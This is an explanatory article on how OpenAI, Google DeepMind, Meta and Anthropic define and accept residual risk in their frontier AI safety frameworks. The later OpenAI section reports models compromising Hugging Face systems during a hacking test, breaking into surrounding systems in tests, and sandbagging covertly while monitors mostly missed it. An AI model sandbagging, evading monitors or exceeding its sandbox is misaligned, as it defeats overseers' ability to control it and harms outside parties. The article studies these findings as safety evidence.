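# Residual Risk and Acceptable Risk in the Safety Frameworks of Frontier AI Companies

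## What do residual risk, acceptable risk and risk tolerance mean?

In the AI industry, a safety framework is a company's published policy on when it may develop or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm. Four of the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, called the Frontier AI Framework until April 2026. They address a few extreme dangers, chiefly models that help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. All four follow broadly the same procedure. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, and the company adds protections if they find any. Someone senior then decides whether the remaining risk is small enough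 to go ahead.

The companies word that last step differently. OpenAI wants the risk "sufficiently minimized", Google wants it at an "acceptable level", Meta wants it at "moderate or lower", and Anthropic now weighs it against benefits. To understand what these phrases require, it helps to start with the vocabulary the companies borrowed from risk management, most of which is older than they are.

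### Inherent risk, safeguards and residual risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have defined most of the terms, though not always in the same way. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a manual for people who draft product safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), a guideline for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be a gain as well as a loss. The Guide 51 definition is more useful for catastrophes because it separates how likely a harm is from how bad it would be.

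Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards in place. Neither ISO vocabulary has an entry for it, but Google assesses it as a separate step. After identifying the risks to look for, staff assess what the model could contribute to a catastrophe without mitigations. They then apply the mitigations, assess the risk that remains, and decide whether to accept it. Meta also tends to test a version of the model without its safety mitigations to get a baseline.

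A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, or protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) from theft. Google and Meta call this a "mitigation." ISO/IEC rank design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, because protection built into a product tends to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be defeated. Monitoring and access limits are guards. Refusal training is harder to place because it changes the model itself, yet users sometimes find ways around it.

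Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The standards and the companies define it in almost the same words. Meta defines it as the level of risk a model presents after mitigations, and Google defines residual risk assessment as the process of evaluating that level. ISO's current vocabulary, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), adds in a note that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified, which an estimate built up from known routes to harm leaves out.

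### Acceptable risk and risk tolerance

Acceptable risk is residual risk that the decision-maker judges low enough to proceed with. Residual risk is a fact about a model and its surroundings, even if nobody can measure it well, but whether that risk is acceptable depends on who is judging it.

The two ISO vocabularies differ on what makes a risk tolerable. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and tie both to "the current values of society". A tolerable level may also reflect cost, fitness for purpose, and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and it should be reviewed when better technology makes further reduction affordable. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines risk tolerance as the "readiness to bear the residual risk" of an organisation or another interested party in pursuit of its objectives. A company using the second definition can decide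 for itself what risk to accept, whereas the first would require it to show that society agrees.

The industry's trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, leans towards the first. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys practice among the Forum's members, who include all four companies. In closing, the Forum leaves open what level of AI risk is acceptable, arguing that developers can be transparent about their thresholds but that the final trade-off needs public debate and suitable governance.

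Risk tolerance can mean a readiness to bear a risk, which is an attitude that outsiders cannot check. Engineers and regulators use the term more strictly, for a limit set in advance on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in civil aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. This limit specifies a severity, a frequency and a unit of exposure. The US Federal Aviation Administration, a regulator with no commercial interest in selling aircraft, set it out in 1988.

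AI companies have partly specified the severity of the harms they are concerned with, but specifying the likelihood is harder. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard definition among its members, but described the harms being considered as severe injury to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's new model, with no safeguards, would add 3 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose too that its safeguards remove 90 percent of that. (Both figures are made up.) Residual risk is the inherent risk multiplied by the share that the safeguards fail to remove:

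3/10,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 3/100,000 per year

Whether this residual risk is acceptable depends on the company's limit, which is not part of the calculation. Two companies with the same model, safeguards and evidence can therefore reach different decisions. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 may release the model, since the residual risk is less than a third of that limit. A company with a limit of 1 in 100,000 may not, since the residual risk is three times its limit, and its safeguards would have to remove about 96.7 percent of the inherent risk before it could release the model.

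Even with a stated limit, the estimates have to be roughly right. If the true inherent risk were 12 in 10,000, four times the company's figure, the residual risk would be 12 in 100,000 and the model would fail even the looser limit. The residual risk would be the same if the company's figure were right but the safeguards removed only 60 percent of the inherent risk. Errors of that size would not be surprising in estimates for an event that has never happened.

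A risk limit can apply to a model's absolute risk or to its marginal risk, which is what it adds to the risk that other available models already pose. If, in the invented case, a rival had already released an equally capable model with weak protections, a would-be attacker would gain little from the new one. Its marginal risk would be close to zero, but its absolute risk, which makes no deduction for rivals, would still be 3 in 100,000. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both baselines. A fixed historical standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others press on. Counting only marginal risk can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. Ten models that each added 3 in 100,000 would each pass the looser limit, but together they would add about 3 in 10,000, three times that limit.

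### Why the frameworks start from abilities

The companies build their frameworks around capability thresholds rather than sums like these. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes this threshold in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines its risk tiers by capability.

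This approach is attractive because people can test an ability. In an uplift study, as Meta describes it, one group attempts a task with the new model, while a control group has only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the new model helps. Such a study may be expensive and imperfect, but it produces a result before anyone is harmed.

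To estimate the yearly chance of an attack from an uplift result, an analyst would need to know how many people want to kill on that scale, how many of them would use this model, how well success in a test carries over to a real laboratory, and how often the authorities would intervene first. There is no record of past cases to count from. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with nuclear engineering, where risk estimates are numerical and often rest on the historical failure rates of components. Estimates for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) remain mostly qualitative, and where numbers exist, they often come from consulting experts. Aviation risk managers also have the advantage of dealing mainly with unintended failures, whereas an attacker can look for the weak point in a safeguard and try again. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level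 of subjective analysis", and Meta calls quantifying risk an imperfect science.

All this is a good reason to begin with capability tests, but a weaker reason to stop there. A capability threshold determines when a company must act, while a risk tolerance sets how much risk may remain afterwards. In the invented example, a model that crossed the threshold would be too dangerous to release without safeguards, but the threshold would not help the company choose between a residual risk of 3 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 100,000.

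A company can't determine whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable by checking the capability threshold again. Monitoring users and guarding the weights don't make a model less capable, so a model that has crossed the threshold will usually still be over it once those safeguards are in place. It is therefore puzzling that Google's glossary says residual risk should come within acceptable levels "as determined by" the framework's capability levels. This rule works for a model that reaches none of those levels, since Google deems its risk acceptable on that ground alone. But once a model is above them, the question is how well its safeguards work, and the levels describe only what the model can do.

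Alongside capability thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum lists a second type, which it calls acceptable development or deployment thresholds, or "residual risk thresholds". These are the criteria for deciding whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold is safe to deploy, or to train further, once it has safeguards. A risk tolerance would belong among these criteria, but the examples that the Forum collects from its members are mostly verbal, such as OpenAI's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks with the ISO standards and found that the thresholds tend to be tied to risk only implicitly, often with no explicit link to likelihood or consequences.

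### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

The practice of starting from capabilities goes back to September 2023. Anthropic (2023) announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the 19th, and a week later METR, then named ARC Evals, described the general idea, on which it had been consulting with several parties. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

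METR wanted five components in such a policy. Limits are the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show that further scaling is unsafe. Protections are the measures needed to contain the danger, and evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs. Response is the developer's readiness to pause if protections fall behind. Accountability covers how outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its commitments and how the developer may change the policy. METR based the limits on capabilities and attached no probability of catastrophe to them. In its example of a model that could help with bioweapons, it asked for "very high reliability" in preventing users from getting such help, but gave no figure.

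METR argued for this design partly because it could win support both from people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and from people who thought it too early to worry. Development would halt if tests revealed dangerous capabilities and continue if they did not. METR acknowledged that this works only if the tests are accurate enough, and warned that the science of such tests was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It allowed that a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals' scaling "unacceptably high" and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, provided it told its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

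In May 2024 the language shifted from capability to risk. At a summit in Seoul on the 21st, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed at first, and four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would deem risks "intolerable" unless mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

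This is in form a promise to state a risk tolerance, with a consequence attached. Unlike the aviation rule, it lets each company decide for itself what risk it finds intolerable. The UK government announced that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Ten months later, METR (2025) wrote in a footnote to an earlier edition of its survey that the field had no agreed answer to how much risk is acceptable and no clear method for deciding.

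## What must OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta show before they accept the remaining risk?

OpenAI, Google and Meta each set a test that a model must pass once its safeguards are in place. The current texts appear to be the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the April 2026 versions of Google's and Meta's frameworks. The tests differ in wording and in the evidence they require, but at all three companies someone inside the company makes the final judgement.

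### What the wording requires

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, such as the chance that a novice makes a known biological weapon. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", such as an expert using the model to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with a Critical capability also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

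The Preparedness Framework mentions keeping residual risk at acceptable levels only in passing, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has made this a formal test since May 2026. The newer document explains how OpenAI meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, while OpenAI (2026) described the older one as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the newer framework, residual risk must fall within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. If it does not, OpenAI holds the model back unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk", which repeats the older framework's wording. OpenAI gives no figure for either standard, but it does commit to recording why it finds a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undo that reasoning.

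The two documents also define the harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower. Both definitions specify only how severe the harm must be. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm for most of the risks in the newer document, but it does not say how likely a disaster of either size can be before it must hold a model back.

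Google's procedure has more steps. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a Tracked Capability Level, where it could cause significant harm, or a Critical Capability Level, where the harm could be severe. If a model reaches either level, staff apply mitigations and assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured and checkable argument that the risk is acceptable. Google then makes a "risk acceptance determination". Google DeepMind (2025) had already described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" when it released the previous version of the framework.

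Under Google's framework, a release can go ahead only if the evidence suggests that mitigations have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Of the three companies, Google comes closest to stating its test in terms of probability, though it gives no figure either. For misuse, the assessors may consider how well the mitigations work, how widely Google will deploy the model, what other companies' models already offer, and how often people have attempted such misuse before. Mitigations should also be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

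Google's advice on protecting model weights is an example of that balancing. For a model at its critical level for cyberattacks, Google recommends security designed to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but judges that the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation, since automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. Google is therefore accepting part of the risk of theft by a state. It explains why, but doesn't give its estimate of that risk.

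Meta's wording appears the most definite. Safeguards must reduce the risk from a High or Critical model to that of a "moderate or lower" one, which could not "substantially contribute" to any of the threat scenarios Meta has listed. A safeguarded model should therefore be about as safe as one that never had the dangerous ability. One scenario is a small cell of people with little skill learning to carry out complex chemical or biological work. A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, but Meta leaves its assessors to decide how big a factor must be to count as material.

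### What counts as evidence

OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure their efficacy, and set a threshold for it. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of residual risk and any notable limitations.

An appendix explains what would count as enough. For misuse, OpenAI can support any of three claims about each plausible known route to harm: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or the people with access will not use the model to cause that harm. For a misaligned model, which might cause harm without any malicious user, OpenAI could argue, for instance, that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values, or that its restricted permissions leave it no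 way to do damage. The evidence might be how much effort testers need to break the safeguards, or how quickly staff fix a newly found weakness.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of this version, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize risk. It did improve its method by assessing each safeguard separately instead of rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. But the appendix requires each route to be "sufficiently addressed" without defining what is sufficient for a route. OpenAI does not publish the efficacy thresholds in the framework, and it describes its examples as illustrative. The requirement also covers only known routes, so it excludes risks that nobody has identified.

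Meta usually assesses residual risk by using threat modelling to judge how far the safeguarded model could still contribute to each scenario. It commits to publishing a preparedness report for each release, with enough evidence to justify its rating. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it includes example pass marks for safeguards and model behaviour in the framework itself.

### Meta's pass marks

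BioTIER tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could support biological weapons development. Meta's acceptance criteria include refusing or otherwise responding safely to at least 80 percent of these requests, and to at least 40 percent under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore meet both thresholds while giving unsafe answers to a fifth of the requests, or to three-fifths under attack. Meta may raise the thresholds for more capable models or riskier deployments, and it also asks for evidence that the model refuses reliably across the relevant threat scenarios.

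These percentages don't measure the probability of harm. Suppose each attack on a model that barely passes has a 60 percent chance of success, independent of earlier attempts, and an attacker needs ten unsafe answers. With one try at each answer, the attacker has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting all ten. With three tries at each, the chance is about 52 percent, even though the model's BioTIER score is the same. Neither figure accounts for how many people attempt an attack, whether Meta bans them, or whether they could carry out the laboratory work.

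Meta sets two more pass marks for what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They apply once a model can, for example, complete most software tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more. The first test, MASK, checks whether a model stays honest under pressure, and Meta asks for a score of at least 40 percent. On the second, Agent Misalignment, the score can be at most 50 percent. Meta does not define that test, but the name suggests it measures how often a model acting as an agent does things its developers did not intend. If so, a model that misbehaved in half the test scenarios would pass.

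That wouldn't mean the model misbehaves half the time in ordinary use, because designers of such tests usually choose situations likely to provoke bad behaviour. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from either score, Meta would need to know how often similar situations arise in real use, how much damage the model could do in them and how often someone would catch it. The marks are still useful because outsiders can compare published scores with them, but Meta treats them as one input to a "holistic assessment" and may revise them.

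### Who accepts the risk

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision to accept residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject its recommendations or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

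Meta named its decision-makers for the first time in April 2026. They are the Chief AI Officer and a subordinate, the Director of Alignment and Risk. One passage of Meta's framework allows either to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Outsiders can therefore tell who is answerable for accepting a risk at OpenAI and Meta, but not at Google. All three companies may consult outside experts, but none needs an outsider's consent.

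### Rivals' models and other exceptions

All three companies judge dangerous abilities against a world without today's AI. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google's misuse levels use a baseline without generative AI, and Meta looks for outcomes that nobody could bring about without general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Google consider rivals' models at the next stage, when they decide how much residual risk to accept.

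OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk already created by other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

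Google attaches fewer conditions. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. It may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights than it recommends, provided the protection at least matches what others apply to similar models. It does not promise to announce either decision. However, for models that could speed up AI research, it does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards. Meta has no comparable clause, though a rival's release could affect its ratings because the control group in its uplift studies may use existing AI models.

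Some exceptions apply regardless of what rivals do. Google can skip the capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its governance function accepts the risk. It can also release a model's weights openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Meta promises to protect the weights of a Critical model only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

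### What happens at the highest level

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set the measure for a Critical model as "Stop" and for a High model as "Do not release". In April 2026, Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", so work can now continue at either level if Meta validates safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The same revision also lowered the main standard for reaching these levels. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now it need only contribute substantially to one, so more models should trigger the controls.

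OpenAI kept its version of "Stop", a commitment to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that Version 2 contained no such standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but let the rest continue.

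On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The reasons included Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a test of hacking ability, compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for risky work and automated monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. If the monitors raised a highest-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

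OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and declared that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends partly on when the promise took effect. If it took effect only at the formal rating, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by then. But the Governance Framework notes that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, as a precaution. Under that practice, the promise applied from 7 August, and some training and testing of Astra continued after that date. The promise doesn't require OpenAI to publish a Critical standard, so it may have specified one internally by then. It does not appear to have published a standard or the expected update, and on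 18 August it still described the revision as future work.

To release Astra, OpenAI had to address both malicious users and harmful actions that the model might take on its own. Much of the public evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident and run without production safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring for users' tasks and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fuller internal report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

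These comparisons show that the safeguards improved, but residual risk also depends on how dangerous the model would be without them. The share of requests that Astra failed to refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. That share is at best a rough measure of how often safeguards fail, since other layers of protection matter too. Even taking it as a fair measure, the risk from misuse would still have risen if Astra's inherent risk were more than about five times Sol's. OpenAI had used the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", for Sol, which it rated only High, so readers cannot tell from the wording whether it accepted more or less risk with Astra.

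Some of OpenAI's own findings weaken the case for monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests and hide the fact, its monitors usually missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if the model tried this covertly. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so. OpenAI replies that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade detection, and that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. In a separate sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. OpenAI adds that, without new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned, it will not accept a further loss of monitoring ability "beyond a limit", which it does not specify.

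## How did Anthropic move from acceptable risk to risk justified by benefits?

Until February 2026, Anthropic held its models to a standard much like those of the other three companies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The current policy does not include this promise. Anthropic now publishes its view of the remaining risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

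### How required safeguards defined acceptable risk

Version 2.2 paired each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard, which Anthropic intended to reduce the risk to acceptable levels. Anthropic never attached a probability to "acceptable". A model had to meet the ASL-3 Standard if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Its protections then had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights had to be well protected against theft by non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

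In practice, the risk was acceptable once the required safeguards were in place. Outsiders could ask whether those safeguards existed and worked, but the policy had no measure of whether they were enough. Anthropic could also change what counted as acceptable by editing the requirements. It did this in version 2.2, in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they had little effect on the risk. It put ASL-3 safeguards into use the same month.

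The promise committed Anthropic to few specific measures for more dangerous models. Anthropic expected to require the ASL-4 standard for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but had not yet defined most of it.

The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

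### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest revision, keeps this structure and covers four dangers.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends every frontier developer show |
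|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Extend such protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same argument, but to a standard that covers well-resourced groups |
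| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research, including AI research | Pursue stronger security, log and monitor AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering users backed by powerful states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

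Anthropic prefers a "strong argument" to a list of controls because it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. The new standard is more flexible but harder to check. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but for now it usually judges its own.

The main new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each danger, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is significant, Anthropic must acknowledge it, even if its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy doesn't specify how to measure those benefits or how far they must outweigh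 the risks.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high, but Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

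The four revisions since February have strengthened outside review and changed some thresholds. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it also stopped guaranteeing all regular staff the completely unredacted version, which now goes to at least 200 employees.

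The July revision also changed the threshold for automated AI research, which determines when Anthropic considers a model "highly capable". In Version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Now the threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. The second condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

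### When Anthropic still promises to delay

That threshold matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

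Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The delay lasts until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall risk reduction. If a single competitor adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

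Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one leading developer is careless. This may well be the most dangerous case, and it is the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. The promises also depend on evidence about what rivals are building in secret, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

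### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

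In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. It also might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards alone. RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

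Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy discouraged candour. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

### An invented example with five developers

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. (The figures are made up.) Any one of these models alone would create a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Each additional model adds only 0.05 percentage points, since most attackers need only one. The total risk is therefore:

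1% + (4 × 0.05%) = 1.2% per year

If any one developer withdrew its model, the total would fall only to 1.15 percent, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.05 percentage points. Under a limit of 0.1 percent a year, all five models would pass on marginal risk but fail on absolute risk, which is 1 percent for each. The five marginal risks add up to 0.25 points, so 0.95 points of the total risk would not appear in any developer's figure.

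Part of Anthropic's argument holds under this calculation. A developer that paused alone would give up a great deal to reduce the total risk by about 4 percent. If its absence made the others less careful and raised their combined risk by more than 0.05 points, the pause would increase the total risk. But a pause could also alarm governments or shame competitors into improving, which would reduce the risk by more than 4 percent. The case against pausing alone therefore depends on a prediction about how others would respond.

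But all five developers can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the risk stays at 1.2 percent. Suppose strong safeguards at all five would cut the total to 0.1 percent. No developer could achieve that alone, and none could tell from its own marginal risk how much they could achieve together. Anthropic wants rules that bind every developer, and its policy requires it to publish absolute risk as well as marginal risk. This problem is a good reason for both.

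A developer that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefits, though Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly require this. If four rivals would create almost the same danger anyway, they would probably also deliver much of the same medical research and useful software.

### Critics and replies

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried most that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They doubted that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it admitted to a high risk in a Risk Report but defended the release. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding Anthropic's new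 reports. They pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They were less troubled by losing the pause commitment itself, since they had already doubted that Anthropic would carry it out and the exception for rivals had always made it conditional. On balance, they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. But they think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

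Others have been much harsher. In November 2026, a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Its signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, also condemned Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

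On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract talented staff and competitors adopt the same practices to keep up. He acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also favours legislation to slow development at the frontier.

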